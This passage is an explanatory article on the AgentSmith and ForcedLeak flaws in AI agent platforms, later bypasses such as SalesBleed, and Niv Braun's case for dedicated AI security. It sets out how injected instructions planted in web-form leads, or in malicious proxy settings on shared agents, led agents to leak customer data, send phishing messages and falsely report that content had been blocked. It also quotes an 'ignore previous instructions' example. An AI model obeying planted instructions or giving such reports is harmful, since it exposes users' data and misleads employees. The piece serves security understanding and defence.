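# Noma Security's AgentSmith and ForcedLeak disclosures and Niv Braun's case for dedicated AI security

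## Who found the two flaws, and what does a reader need to know to follow them?

Researchers at Noma Security, an Israeli company, found two security flaws, AgentSmith and ForcedLeak, in platforms for building AI agents and made them public in 2025. An AI agent is a language model connected to data and tools, so it can look up information and take actions as well as answer questions. AgentSmith affected LangSmith, a service from the company LangChain where developers test language-model applications and share prompts and agents in a public library called the Prompt Hub. ForcedLeak affected Agentforce, which customers of the business-software company Salesforce use to build agents that work on their sales records. Either flaw could have let an attacker collect a company's private data. Noma sells security software for AI, and its chief executive, Niv Braun, argues that AI agents need their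 own security tools.

### The company and its researchers

Braun and Alon Tron, the chief technology officer, founded Noma in 2023. They had served together in Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit. Braun told VentureBeat (2024) that the idea came from their time there, when data scientists had nothing like the tools that helped software engineers work securely. The company stayed out of public view until its launch on 31 October 2024, which SiliconANGLE covered in *Israeli AI security startup Noma launches with $32M* (2024). It had 20 employees then, according to CTech's *AI security platform Noma raises $25 million Series A*, and about 150 by September 2026.

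Before Noma, Braun was a security manager in Unit 8200 and then led the security products business at the software company Verint, according to *Niv Braun*, a short biography from the security training organisation SANS. He is also a core member of the OWASP AI Exchange, an open project that writes guidance on securing AI systems.

Noma's products have changed since the launch. In 2024 Braun described three of them to VentureBeat: checks on the data and software that go into a model, an inventory of the models a company uses, and live monitoring of AI applications for attacks. By 2026 the company listed posture management (finding a customer's AI systems and checking their settings), red teaming (attacking those systems to find weaknesses), detection and response while the systems run, and access control. The focus has moved from mostly data scientists and their pipelines to mostly agents,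 whether they run in the cloud, on an employee's laptop or inside tools that let office staff build agents without programming. Noma's researchers had reported AgentSmith to LangChain two days before the launch, so they were working on agents somewhat before the company's sales material focused on them.

Braun runs Noma, but other people found the flaws. Sasi Levi, Noma's security research lead, and Gal Moyal signed the AgentSmith report, which The Hacker News (2025), a security news site, quoted in its coverage. Levi also led the work on ForcedLeak, and the programmer Simon Willison credited that finding to Levi and Noma in his blog post *ForcedLeak*. Levi spent years writing software and managing developers before moving into bug bounties, which are rewards companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws. He says he reached the global top ten for both PayPal and Google.

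Levi's team is called Noma Labs. He described how it works in a September 2026 interview, CTech's *Noma*. The team is small and senior, and a project usually starts with a new AI product, agent framework or developer platform. The researchers first work out the architecture. They ask where untrusted input enters, what the model trusts, what permissions and tools the agent has, and where information can leave the system. Then they try to break the assumptions they found. Those questions fit both 2025 cases quite well. In AgentSmith, the untrusted input was a shared agent with an attacker's server in its settings, and in ForcedLeak it was text that a stranger typed into a web form.

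After finding a flaw, the team reproduces it, works out what damage it could do, reports it to the vendor and looks for the same design in other products. Levi told CTech that he is more interested in why a whole product category might share a flaw than in any single instance. Noma's engineers also use the findings to build protections into its product, which gives the company a commercial reason to find agent flaws and present them as serious. LangChain and Salesforce each changed their products in response, so the evidence that the flaws existed does not come only from Noma. Noma's claims about how severe the flaws were, and what they imply for other agents, have less outside support.

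### Why a model can take data for instructions

An attack on an ordinary chatbot changes what the chatbot says, but Levi told CTech that with an agent, the impact comes increasingly from changing what the model does. An agent works with the permissions of the employee who uses it, so it can open the customer database if that employee can. An outsider without those permissions may not need to steal a password, because influencing some text that the agent will read can be enough.

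This works because a language model receives all its text as one long sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts what comes next. That sequence includes the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and any web page, email or database record the agent has fetched. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, point out that these sources deserve very different levels of trust, yet the same layers of the network process all of them, with no hard boundary between instructions and data.

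Older software had a similar problem, which engineers solved. In an SQL injection attack, someone types database commands into a field meant for, say, a surname, and a badly written program runs them. A parameterised query prevents this by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that nothing equivalent exists for current language models, since inside the model there is "only ever 'next token'". Developers can lower the risk by labelling outside text as data, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) makes the same point as David C, that labels and warnings, though useful, do not amount to a security boundary.

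Attacks that exploit this are called prompt injection. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the malicious instruction to the AI system. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides the instruction in content that a model later reads while working for someone else. David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs against a job description. A candidate adds hidden text to a CV, telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. When the recruiter feeds in the CV, the model may treat that text as part of its task. The attack would be direct if the candidate typed the same text to a recruitment chatbot.

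A model does not always obey an instruction planted in the text it reads. Gupta and Tembey ran 2,000 injection attacks against each of two openly available models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, and counted an attack as successful only when the model materially did what the injected text asked. Qwen complied 800 times and Gemma 569 times. The counts don't reflect natural success rates, because the researchers had replaced some failed attacks with strengthened versions that worked. Even a model that notices an injection may not defend against it. Gupta and Tembey cite work by Dong and colleagues on a small model, Qwen3-8B, covering 634 turns in which a detector had correctly flagged an injection. In 47% of those turns, the model explicitly recognised the risk but took no defensive action.

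ForcedLeak is a case of indirect prompt injection. AgentSmith is a different kind of flaw, though news reports tend to group both under AI agent security. In AgentSmith, the victim's traffic went to the attacker's server before it reached a model, so the attacker did not have to fool the model.

### Proxies, allowlists and browser rules

The server in the AgentSmith case was a proxy, which passes messages between a user and a service. Many companies run proxies for routine purposes such as logging or filtering. When a program sends its requests to a proxy as though the proxy were the AI service, the proxy's operator can read the prompts and any attached files, and can alter the answers on the way back. The user may notice nothing, because answers still arrive. The operator also receives the API key, a secret string that identifies the customer's account to the AI service. Anyone who holds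 the key can use the account and run up its bill.

ForcedLeak relied on a different mechanism, the allowlist, which is a list of the addresses a system may contact, with all others blocked. Security engineers generally prefer allowlists to blocklists, which list what is bad and let everything else through. David C warns against relying on blocklists to stop prompt injection, since an attacker can rephrase a forbidden sentence in endless ways. An allowlist of addresses avoids that problem, but the domains on it can change owners. If a company lets a domain's registration lapse and forgets to remove it from the list, the system will still treat the domain as trusted after someone else buys it.

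A Content Security Policy (CSP) is an allowlist that a website sends to the browser along with a page. The browser enforces it by loading images, scripts and other content only from the sources the policy allows. Noma's post *ForcedLeak* (2025) reproduces Salesforce's rule for images, which listed 22 domain patterns, including one for a domain that had expired.

People guard against images because requesting one can leak data. When a browser loads an image, it sends the image's full address to the server that hosts it, and that address can have extra text on the end. If an attacker can get a customer's email address written into the image address, the attacker's server receives it as soon as the browser tries to load the image, even if no image exists. Security researchers call this exfiltration, which means moving data out of a system to a place the attacker controls.

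### Scores, numbers and disclosure

Reports on both flaws lead with a score from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10 using standard questions about how an attacker would exploit it and what it would expose. FIRST, a US non-profit organisation, owns the specification. In current versions, AgentSmith's 8.8 counts as high (7.0 to 8.9) and ForcedLeak's 9.4 as critical (9.0 or above).

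The score does not measure how likely an attack is. NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics*, a page from the US standards institute that runs the National Vulnerability Database, states that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". The usual published figure is the base score, which covers only the flaw's built-in characteristics. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* explains that the producer sets this figure on worst-case assumptions, and that each organisation should then adjust it for its own systems and for what attackers are doing. NIST's analysts also assume the worst when information is missing, and give a published flaw with no details at all a 10.

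Noma, which found ForcedLeak, also assigned its 9.4 severity score, according to Çelebi (2025) in the technology site Dataconomy. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* adds that the first rating was 9.1. The score may be accurate, and a route from a public web form to a customer database would worry most security teams, but it is a worst-case figure from a company that sells protection against this type of attack. In its AgentSmith report, The Hacker News gave the 8.8 score without saying who assigned it.

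A CVE number identifies a flaw in a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, so that vendors, customers and journalists can be sure they are discussing the same one. For example, EchoLeak, a related flaw that the research group Aim Labs found in a Microsoft product, is CVE-2025-32711, where 2025 is the year and 32711 is a serial number. CVE Numbering Authorities, which can be the vendor itself or a security organisation, issue the numbers. BeyondMachines' *Critical flaw in Salesforce Agentforce enables data exfiltration through AI agent exploitation* listed ForcedLeak's number as pending, and The Hacker News gave none for AgentSmith.

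NIST's database works from CVE records, so it offers no independent assessment of a flaw without a CVE number. Even a flaw with a number may not get a score from NIST, which since April 2026 has no longer routinely added its own severity score when the numbering authority has already supplied one (The Hacker News, 2026). eSecurity Planet's *NIST Scales Back Vulnerability Scoring in 2026 as CVE Volume Surges* (2026) reports that NIST now keeps its full analysis for flaws that attackers are known to exploit, flaws in systems the US government uses, and flaws in software it classes as critical.

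Both cases went through coordinated disclosure, the usual practice for reporting security flaws. The researcher reports the flaw privately, the vendor confirms it and prepares a fix, and the researcher publishes the details once the fix is in place. The private stage keeps attackers from learning of the flaw before it is fixed. Publication lets customers check whether they were exposed, and the prospect of it gives the vendor a reason to fix the flaw quickly.

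| | AgentSmith (LangChain) | ForcedLeak (Salesforce) |
|---|---|---|
| Noma reports the flaw privately | 29 October 2024 | 28 July 2025 |
| Vendor has a fix in place | 6 November 2024 | by 8 September 2025 |
| Noma publishes | 17 June 2025 | 25 September 2025 |
| CVSS score | 8.8 (high) | 9.4 (critical) |

LangChain fixed its flaw in eight days, and Noma then waited more than seven months to publish. Salesforce acknowledged Noma's report within three days and took about six weeks to make its fixes. According to Noma's timeline, Salesforce's security team does not tell researchers when to expect a fix. Noma published 17 days after the fixes. LangChain made its main change on its own servers, so its users had nothing to install. Noma urged Salesforce customers to apply Salesforce's recommended settings immediately and to search their existing sales leads for planted instructions.

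## How did AgentSmith work, and what did LangChain fix?

AgentSmith combined two ordinary LangSmith features, the public Prompt Hub and a setting that let a prompt's author choose the server it ran on. An attacker could publish an agent whose saved settings pointed to the attacker's server. Anyone who tried the agent sent their data there.

### The Prompt Hub and the Proxy Provider setting

When LangChain opened the hub in September 2023, it said it wanted developers to have one place to find good prompts, which were then scattered across blog posts and Twitter threads (LangChain, 2023). Visitors could sort the prompts by favourites, views or downloads. A "Try it" button opened any prompt in the playground, a page where the user types an input and sees the model's answer. At first the hub held only prompt templates. Later entries could also include model settings, and many worked as agents,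 which is why reports on AgentSmith use "prompt" and "agent" almost interchangeably.

To run a prompt in the playground, a user had to enter an API key from a model company such as OpenAI. At the launch, LangChain promised to store these keys only in the user's browser and use them only to communicate directly with the model services.

According to LangChain's *Run the playground against an OpenAI-compliant model provider/proxy*, a user could select Proxy Provider in the OpenAI settings and run a prompt on any server that accepts requests in OpenAI's format. OpenAI publishes this format, and many other companies run servers that accept it. A company might use the setting to test a prompt on a model it hosts itself, or to send requests through an internal gateway that logs them. Users could also save the configuration for reuse.

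### From a shared agent to a stolen key

The attacker would build an agent that looked useful, set its Proxy Provider to the address of a server they controlled, and share the agent on the hub. The shared agent kept its saved settings, so anyone who opened it got the proxy address along with the prompt.

If a user pressed "Try It" on the agent and typed a request, the request would go to the attacker's server. The Hacker News reported that the server could collect the user's prompts, documents, images and voice inputs, as well as the OpenAI API key. The key was exposed because every request to OpenAI has to include one. Encrypting the connection would not have helped, because the attacker was the recipient and encryption protects a message only in transit.

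A single session with the agent exposed the key and whatever the user sent. LangSmith users can also copy a public agent into their company's workspace to adapt it and share it with colleagues. A copy of this agent kept the attacker's address in its settings, so every later request to it also went through the attacker's server. Those requests would probably contain more real company data than a first test.

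The attack worked through a network setting that users inherited from a stranger, so it didn't require prompt injection. NHI Mgmt Group, which publishes guidance on securing software accounts and agents, pointed out in June 2026 that users review the prompt, but the proxy setting controls where the data goes. Reading the prompt carefully would not have revealed the attack.

This resembles a malicious package in a software repository. Developers routinely build programs from packages that strangers publish on sites such as npm, a public library of JavaScript code, and attackers sometimes upload packages that steal passwords or keys. VIPS's *LangChain Hub*, a page for engineering students, describes the hub as the "npm for prompts". Thomas Richards of the software security company Black Duck drew the same comparison in comments quoted in *Vulnerability in Public Repository Could Enable Hijacked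 LLM Responses* (Alger, 2025). He expects repositories such as the Prompt Hub to keep attracting malicious uploads until they vet what people publish. LangChain warns in its current documentation that it neither reviews nor endorses public prompts and that people use them at their own risk.

Unlike a malicious package, which can run the attacker's code on the victim's computer, the proxy in an AgentSmith agent could only read and change the traffic that passed through it.

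### What Noma demonstrated and what it warned about

Noma demonstrated the interception. Alger reports that its researchers put malicious proxy settings on an uploaded prompt, extracted sensitive information and impersonated a language model, presumably by having their server answer in the model's place.

Hackread's *AgentSmith Flaw in LangSmith's Prompt Hub Exposed User API Keys, Data* reports that, according to Noma, an attacker with the stolen key might get into the victim's OpenAI account and download datasets stored there. The attacker could also use up the company's quota, which might temporarily cut off the company's access. Nobody has reported any of this happening to a real victim. The quota attack is the most plausible, because it needs only a working key. Access to stored data would depend on what the company kept in its account and what the key allowed.

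Any proxy can alter the answers that pass through it. Hackread describes a more advanced attack in which altered answers lead to fraud or wrong automated decisions. To cause this harm, the attacker would also need to know what the victim used the agent for and make changes that nobody noticed.

Most coverage focused on the key. Cox (2025), a security researcher outside Noma, argued in *60,000 Ways To Get AI Agents Wrong* that losing the rest of the traffic could be much worse, since it might include health records or national security information. This is a good point, because a company can cancel a stolen key within minutes but can't take back a copied document. Cox's description of the potential damage as "nearly unfathomable" is less well supported. It rests partly on the size of LangSmith's customers, which include Microsoft, DHL, Moody's and The Home Depot, and there is no sign that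 any of them ran a malicious agent.

The other security executives Alger quoted mostly recommended something close to what their own companies sell. Eric Schwake of Salt Security, which protects APIs, called for continuous monitoring of API traffic. Dave Gerry of Bugcrowd, which organises security testing, advised companies to test before they deploy. Richards had the most practical advice for anyone who had used a malicious proxy, which was to replace the keys and any other secrets and check the logs for misuse.

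### LangChain's response in 2024

The Hacker News describes the fix of 6 November 2024 as a change on LangChain's servers and a warning about data exposure, shown when someone tries to clone an agent with a custom proxy. LangChain also put a permanent banner on the description pages of such agents. BeyondMachines' *LangChain patches vulnerability called "AgentSmith" that exposed API Keys and user data* describes the warning and the banner as the fix itself. Neither outlet explains what the server change did, or whether it affected copies that companies had already made.

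LangChain kept the setting, which its current documentation lists as "OpenAI Compatible Endpoint", with a field for the server's address. Removing it would have taken a useful feature away from companies that run their own models. Users who see the warnings still have to judge whether an unfamiliar address is safe.

LangChain does not appear to have published its own advisory on AgentSmith, but BeyondMachines reproduces a statement from the company. LangChain said the flaw was limited to public sharing on the Prompt Hub and affected only people who chose to interact with malicious public prompts, "a small subset of our user base". It added that private agents and enterprise deployments were unaffected. That assurance was too broad. It was true of agents a company had written itself, but a company that had cloned a malicious agent would have had a leaking copy in its own workspace.

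Noma and LangChain both said they found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. LangChain runs the hub, so it was in a good position to check, but the news reports do not explain how either company looked. Attackers have targeted keys on a comparable platform. Brinsa (2026), in *Your AI Evaluator Holds Keys Worth Stealing*, reports that in October 2026 an intruder obtained 29 keys from Comet, the company behind the testing platform Opik, through a flaw in Opik's settings for AI providers.

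Some reports called AgentSmith critical, although its CVSS score of 8.8 is just below the critical range. BeyondMachines confirms that the vulnerability has no CVE number, possibly because LangChain fixed it on its own servers, so users had no software version to look up or replace.

### The same kind of redirection in 2026

A warning on a web page reaches only the people who open that page, but programs can also load prompts from the hub directly through LangSmith's software development kits (SDKs), libraries that developers build into their own applications. LangChain's launch announcement showed how to do this with one short command. On 13 May 2026, LangChain published an advisory about a flaw in this route, CVE-2026-45134. The full text is in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2582* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software. LangChain credits the first report to the user @Moaaz-0x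 and does not mention Noma.

The program requests a public prompt by its author's handle and the prompt's name. The SDK then downloads a file called a manifest, which holds the prompt and any saved settings, and turns it into working objects inside the program, a step called deserialisation. The settings can include a base URL, the address where the program sends its model requests. A stranger who wrote the manifest could choose that address, and the program might send its prompts, retrieved documents and credentials there. The older SDKs treated a stranger's manifest the same as one from the developer's own organisation.

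This flaw also allowed attacks that AgentSmith did not depend on. A manifest could inject prompts containing malicious instructions for the model. It could also read passwords and keys from the program's environment variables (settings that a server passes to the programs it runs), but only if the developer had turned on the `secrets_from_env` option. Another option, `include_model`, loads the saved model along with the prompt. It is off by default, and LangChain says that turning it on materially increases the risk.

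LangChain considers an application exposed if it loads a public prompt that an untrusted or compromised account has published or changed, and uses it without checking the contents. By default, the program loads the version the author saved most recently, so a prompt that was harmless when a developer first read it can become dangerous later. Developers can reduce this risk by requesting a specific saved version, an option LangChain describes in its documentation.

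The flaw scored 7.1, also in the high band. The published breakdown of that score lists the possible loss of confidentiality as high and the attacker's ability to tamper with data as low. News reports on AgentSmith give only its total of 8.8, so it is hard to tell why it scored higher.

Every version of the SDKs was vulnerable before the fixes in Python version 0.8.0 and JavaScript/TypeScript version 0.6.0. GCVE's *GHSA-3644-Q5CJ-C5C7* (2026) also lists two related Python packages, `langchain` before version 0.3.30 and `langchain-classic` before 1.0.7. The vulnerable versions therefore include those that developers were using in November 2024, when LangChain added its warnings about AgentSmith. The warnings could not have protected programs using those versions, because an application that loads a prompt unattended on a company's server never displays the hub's banner.

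The 2026 fix is stricter. The new SDKs refuse to load another account's public prompt unless the developer adds a setting named `dangerously_pull_public_prompt`. LangChain tells developers to add it only after reviewing the prompt itself, because trusting the publishing account is not enough. The setting also appears in the program's code, where a colleague can question it. Developers get this protection only if they install the new version, whereas LangChain could make its 2024 changes for everyone at once.

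There is little sign of attacks on this flaw either. The US cybersecurity agency CISA listed exploitation as "none" on 2 June 2026 in MITRE's *CVE-2026-45134* (2026). CVEFeed's *CVE-2026-45134* lists one public proof of concept, which would make it easier to attack programs that still use an old version.

In 2023 LangChain argued against treating prompts as traditional code, because it wanted colleagues who don't program to help write them. But in the 2026 advisory it told organisations to treat prompts as "executable configuration" and review them as carefully as application code.

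The new block does not cover prompts in an organisation's own workspace. An attacker who steals an employee's LangSmith key or takes over an account could plant a malicious prompt there, and LangChain makes customers responsible for preventing this. Miggo Security found a flaw in LangSmith itself, CVE-2026-25750, that let an attacker take over the account of a logged-in user who clicked a malicious link. LangChain fixed it on its cloud service in December 2025, within two weeks of the report.

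An employee could also clone a malicious prompt from the public hub into the company's workspace. The SDK would then treat the copy as the company's own and load it without the new setting, so the company would still depend on the employee heeding the warning LangChain added in 2024.

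## How did ForcedLeak work, and what did Salesforce fix?

ForcedLeak let an attacker plant instructions for a company's Agentforce agent by filling in a form on the company's website. The text went into the company's customer relationship management (CRM) system, its database of contacts, leads and deals, and had no effect until an employee asked the agent to handle the enquiry. The agent then followed the attacker's instructions as well as the employee's, and customer data left through the employee's browser. Unlike AgentSmith, the attack relied on a model treating data as instructions. It also relied on an out-of-date entry in Salesforce's list of trusted domains.

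### How Noma built the attack

The form came from Web-to-Lead, a Salesforce feature that saves each submission of a public web form as a lead, the CRM record for a possible customer. Companies use these forms at trade shows and in marketing campaigns, and visitors can fill them in without an account. Noma turned the feature on for its research.

The researchers first asked the agent what colour red and yellow make, and it answered "Orange". Noma concluded that Salesforce had put too few limits on what the agent would respond to. The answer shows that the agent wasn't restricted to Salesforce topics, but an agent that refused every off-topic question might have been just as vulnerable. It would still have to answer questions about leads, and the attack asked for data about leads.

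Next they looked for a field with room for instructions. They chose the Description, which accepted 42,000 characters. The form allowed only 40 for a first name or company and 80 for a last name or email address. The text they planted was about 400 characters long, so even a limit of 1,000 would not have stopped them.

Planted text has no effect until the agent reads it, so the researchers also wrote a request that an employee might make. In it, the employee asks the agent to check a lead named Alice Bob, answer the lead's questions and draft an email with the results.

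Finally, the researchers needed to get the data past Salesforce's Content Security Policy. They paid $5 for the expired domain that the policy still allowed and set up a server on Amazon's cloud to record every incoming request.

Noma says the theft required getting past this policy. The expired domain may not have been the only way to do that. The policy also allowed images from any address under an Amazon cloud services domain, where Amazon's customers can host their own content. Noma does not say whether it tested that route.

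### How an image request carries data

Suppose a bakery's web page includes a picture with the address `bakery.example/cake.png?flavour=lemon`. The part before the question mark identifies the file to send, and the rest is extra information that the bakery's server can use or ignore. Either way, the server can log the whole address, and the baker can read "lemon" in the log. If a program had replaced "lemon" with a customer's email address, the baker could read that instead.

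Noma's planted text was a numbered list of four items, written like questions from a customer. In the first three, Noma asked how many leads the company had, repeated the colour question, and requested the leads' email addresses. In the last, Noma asked the agent to end its message with a preview image and supplied the image's code, leaving a gap in the image's address for the email addresses.

SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* describes this as a mixture of harmless and malicious instructions. Noma does not explain the harmless ones, which may have made the list look more like a real enquiry or helped the researchers see that the agent was working through it. When the agent's reply appeared, the browser requested the image from a domain that was still approved, and Noma's server received the email addresses.

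### What Noma extracted and what it inferred

The employee's request made the attack easier. It told the agent to "respond to" the lead's questions, and the planted text was a list of questions, so the agent was partly doing what the employee had asked. If the employee had asked only for the lead's phone number, the agent might have ignored the list. Noma calls its wording the "Final Optimized Prompt", which suggests the researchers tried others first, but Noma does not report how many they tried or how often the attack worked.

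The scenario is still realistic. Companies collect leads so they can reply to them, and a salesperson could easily type something similar. The employee did not have to open an attachment or click a suspicious link, so the usual phishing advice would not have helped. An attentive employee might have noticed a list of other people's email addresses in the reply, but by then the browser would probably have requested the image.

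The only data Noma reports extracting is the email addresses of leads. Its list of what an attacker might obtain is much longer:

- customers' contact details and the history of the company's dealings with them, going back months or years
- sales forecasts and deals in progress, which could reveal business strategy
- internal communications
- data from other software connected to Salesforce.

Noma also warns that attackers could change CRM records, keep long-term access and move into connected systems.

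An agent that leaks the email addresses of leads would probably leak their phone numbers too. It could reach deals or internal messages only if the company had given it permission. The agent would have to take further actions to change records or enter another system, and Noma's published test did not include any.

There is no public evidence that anyone used ForcedLeak against a real company. LangChain said it had found no sign that AgentSmith was abused, but Salesforce did not address the question in its statement to Hackread and other outlets. Noma was able to buy the approved domain, so an attacker could not have been using it to collect data at that moment. However, an attacker could have owned it earlier and let it lapse again, or used a different approved domain.

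### What Salesforce changed in 2025

After Noma's report in July 2025, Salesforce regained control of the expired domain, which closed the route Noma had used. As a broader measure, Salesforce began enforcing a list called Trusted URLs for Agentforce and for Einstein, its other generative AI service, on 8 September, according to Martin (2025) in *Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed*.

Under the new rule, an administrator at the customer company must approve any outside web address that an agent writes or contacts. PromptArmor's *One key way Salesforce mitigates AI risk* explains how this works in Agentforce's chat window. Before the reply appears, Salesforce replaces each unapproved address with a notice that it has removed a URL. If the address belonged to an image, the browser has nothing to request, so no data leaves. The same step removes links to fake login pages. It supplements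 the Content Security Policy.

This protection has drawbacks for customers. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* warned that agents might stop working properly if they linked to outside documentation or feedback forms that nobody had approved. When an administrator adds an address, the approval applies to the company's whole Salesforce system, not just its agents.

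The new lists could develop the same fault as the old one, because domains that customers approve can expire too. Customers also need to approve some sites where strangers can publish. Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)*, a guide to a newer product that removes unapproved addresses by default, uses Google Docs as its example of an address to add. PromptArmor advises administrators to avoid broad patterns that cover sites with user-generated content, and to allow images only from domains that need to supply them.

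In an alert quoted by The Hacker News (2025), Salesforce described the list as a "defense-in-depth control" that keeps data from escaping "after a successful prompt injection". Defence in depth means using several layers of protection, so that one still works if another fails. Salesforce did not claim to have stopped prompt injection, and a stranger could still put instructions in a lead that the agent might follow. In its statement to the press, Salesforce called the security landscape for prompt injection "complex and evolving".

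Salesforce was also working to limit what a misled agent could do. In August 2025, between Noma's report and the September fix, it published two entries in its *Security Advisories* requiring a person to confirm certain Agentforce actions, including updating a customer's contact details, cancelling an order and resetting a password. Salesforce gave prompt injection as the reason but did not mention Noma, and the advisories it listed up to 2 October do not include one for ForcedLeak.

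These confirmations make Noma's warning about altered records more credible, since Salesforce evidently thought an injected instruction might trigger such changes. But they probably would not have stopped ForcedLeak itself, because the agent in Noma's test only read some records and wrote a reply, and neither action is listed in the advisories.

Customers can add their own protections. Noma recommended checking form submissions for signs of injection. Salesforce offers a detector for this, but PromptArmor found that it was still in beta and that Salesforce appeared to train AI on the data of customers who turned it on. Chrissa Constantine of Black Duck told Hackread that companies should secure the forms and other software around an agent, so that injection is harder and does less harm when it succeeds. This advice is sensible because Salesforce had not found a way to prevent injection altogether.

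### How the protection held up in 2026

Two other security companies later used public lead forms to take data out of Agentforce. Capsule Security reported the first of these attacks in April 2026, along with a similar one on Microsoft's Copilot Studio, according to OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026). Capsule called the Salesforce flaw PipeLeak. The news site Claw Times reports that the agent retrieved lead data and emailed it out, and that Capsule found no limit on the amount. A filter on web addresses in the agent's replies does little to stop data sent by email. Salesforce said it had fixed the specific scenario and that agents now needed human confirmation by default before taking email actions.

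The second attack, SalesBleed, tested the 2025 fix more directly. Zenity Labs, the research team of another company that sells security for AI agents, published it on 24 September 2026, almost exactly a year after ForcedLeak. As in Noma's attack, the instructions arrived through Web-to-Lead and took effect when an employee asked about the lead. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Zenity then got data past the Trusted URLs control by using a gap in how the control recognised web addresses.

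Zenity's test also supports Noma's warning that deals were at risk, which Noma had only inferred. Noma had taken email addresses from leads, whereas Zenity's agent also reached accounts (the records of a company's customers) and disclosed company names and deal sizes. Zenity said the instruction could have been written to retrieve anything the agent's search tool could reach, which in a typical setup would include contacts, but that claim is again an inference.

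According to a Russian news report, *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM* (Antipov, 2026), even after the data had left, Agentforce could tell the employee that security policy had blocked the content. An employee who saw that message would have had little reason to report a leak.

SalesBleed also extended to Slack, the workplace chat service that Salesforce owns. A planted lead could make the agent post phishing messages in a company's internal discussions without having to ask the employee first, and the messages did not clearly show who had prompted them. Colleagues would probably trust a message from their own company's agent more than an email from a stranger. Salesforce had said in its advisory of 25 August 2025 that it was applying human confirmation to all standard Agentforce actions. A year later, this Slack action still lacked it, although Antipov describes the action as part of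 a standard set.

Zenity reported the problems on 1 June 2026. Poireault dates the fix for the web-address gap to 18 August. In the Japanese news report *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性*, 三村 (2026) writes that the fix was confirmed on 19 August, so the two accounts probably describe the same repair. The repair took about 11 weeks, compared with six for the main ForcedLeak fix. Salesforce began showing who was behind an agent's Slack messages by 20 August, and by 21 September it also required the user to confirm before the agent posted. 三村 found no CVE number for SalesBleed and no public sign that attackers had used it.

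ForcedLeak, PipeLeak and SalesBleed all began with text from a stranger that the agent treated as instructions. Each time, Salesforce's published fixes mainly limited where the agent could send data or what it could do without asking. This approach is reasonable while nobody can reliably stop prompt injection, and it blocked the attacks the researchers had demonstrated. But it requires Salesforce to find every way data can get out, and within about a year outside researchers found two it had missed.

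Blocking a route for data to leave does not remove a planted lead from a customer's database either. Antipov points out that the text stays in the record, and each new request about that lead could trigger the hidden instructions again. Companies that used Agentforce with public forms before these fixes therefore still have good reason to follow Noma's 2025 advice to search their old leads.

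## How did Braun argue from such findings, and does the argument hold?

Braun argues that AI agents behave so differently from ordinary software that companies need security tools made for agents. He does not appear to have publicly cited AgentSmith or ForcedLeak as evidence for this. The two flaws support much of what he says about the problem, but they give less support to his solution, because Noma does not seem to have published a test showing that its product would have stopped either one.

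### Who drew the lessons from the two flaws

Braun comes closest to naming either flaw in a press release of 8 October 2025, 13 days after Noma published ForcedLeak. The release announced that the research firm Gartner had named Noma a "Cool Vendor" in AI security (Noma Security, 2025). It quotes Braun on customers' need for visibility and controls, and mentions ForcedLeak only afterwards, in the company's own text. Five days later, Noma announced another award and quoted Braun, who again named neither flaw, on the value of a "platform approach".

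Braun's colleagues drew the specific lessons. Levi and Moyal wrote the AgentSmith report. Levi told The Hacker News that ForcedLeak showed the importance of "proactive AI security and governance", and that a cheap discovery can prevent millions in damage. Tron, the chief technology officer, made the strongest claims. Çelebi quotes him calling a compromised agent "game over" and saying an attacker could tell it "to do whatever". Çelebi reports that this would include deleting entire databases. But in Noma's published test, the agent only read leads and wrote a reply.

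### The steps of Braun's argument

Braun put more weight on ordinary security before Noma's launch. At that time he appeared in a segment sponsored by Noma. SC Media introduced it by saying that much of AI security comes down to "boring, but important" topics that software security teams have handled for decades. In the segment, Braun explained the difference between AI-related and AI-specific security. "AI-related" presumably refers to familiar problems around AI systems, such as protecting sensitive datasets, and "AI-specific" to problems that come from the models themselves.

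By the summer of 2025, Braun was talking mainly about agents. When Noma raised $100 million, he told Channel Insider (*Guardrails for AI Agents*, 2025) that autonomy "substantially magnified" AI's existing risks, since an agent might run code in a live system or give customers refunds. He made a similar case for the Agentic Risk Map, a Noma tool that shows which systems a compromised agent could affect. Security teams are "flying blind", he said in Ynetnews' *As AI agents gain autonomy, new security risks emerge across enterprises*. He gave the example of an attacker using a customer support agent to transfer money, steal data and send malicious emails to staff.

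Braun gave the fullest version to the news site TechNadu, in an interview with Pandagle, in *AI Observability*. It has four steps:

- Agents act on what they read. Braun calls prompt injection "social engineering for AI". If the manipulated model can query a database or send messages, the result is an action.
- Existing security tools were built for fixed infrastructure and predictable code. They scan the code, check the settings and look for known flaws. A model can respond very differently to slightly different inputs, so one audit is not enough.
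- Companies often do not know which agents they run or what those agents can reach. Teams set permissions once and never revisit them, and agents on developers' laptops are especially hard to see.
- Companies therefore need an inventory of their agents, live monitoring of every prompt, response and tool call, and checks on the models and tools they take from public sources.

Braun's example in the interview is a flaw that Noma found in Google Gemini. He says an attacker could take over an account by sending a message with a hidden instruction, and the user only had to open it. He does not name the flaw, and Noma's best-known Gemini finding, GeminiJack, only partly fits his description. According to SC Media's *Google addresses 'GeminiJack' exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise*, the attacker planted instructions in an email, calendar invite or shared document, and they took effect when an employee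 ran a routine search. The attacker could then steal emails, calendars and documents, which is serious but is not an account takeover. Braun either meant a different flaw or overstated this one.

### How the steps fare against the two cases

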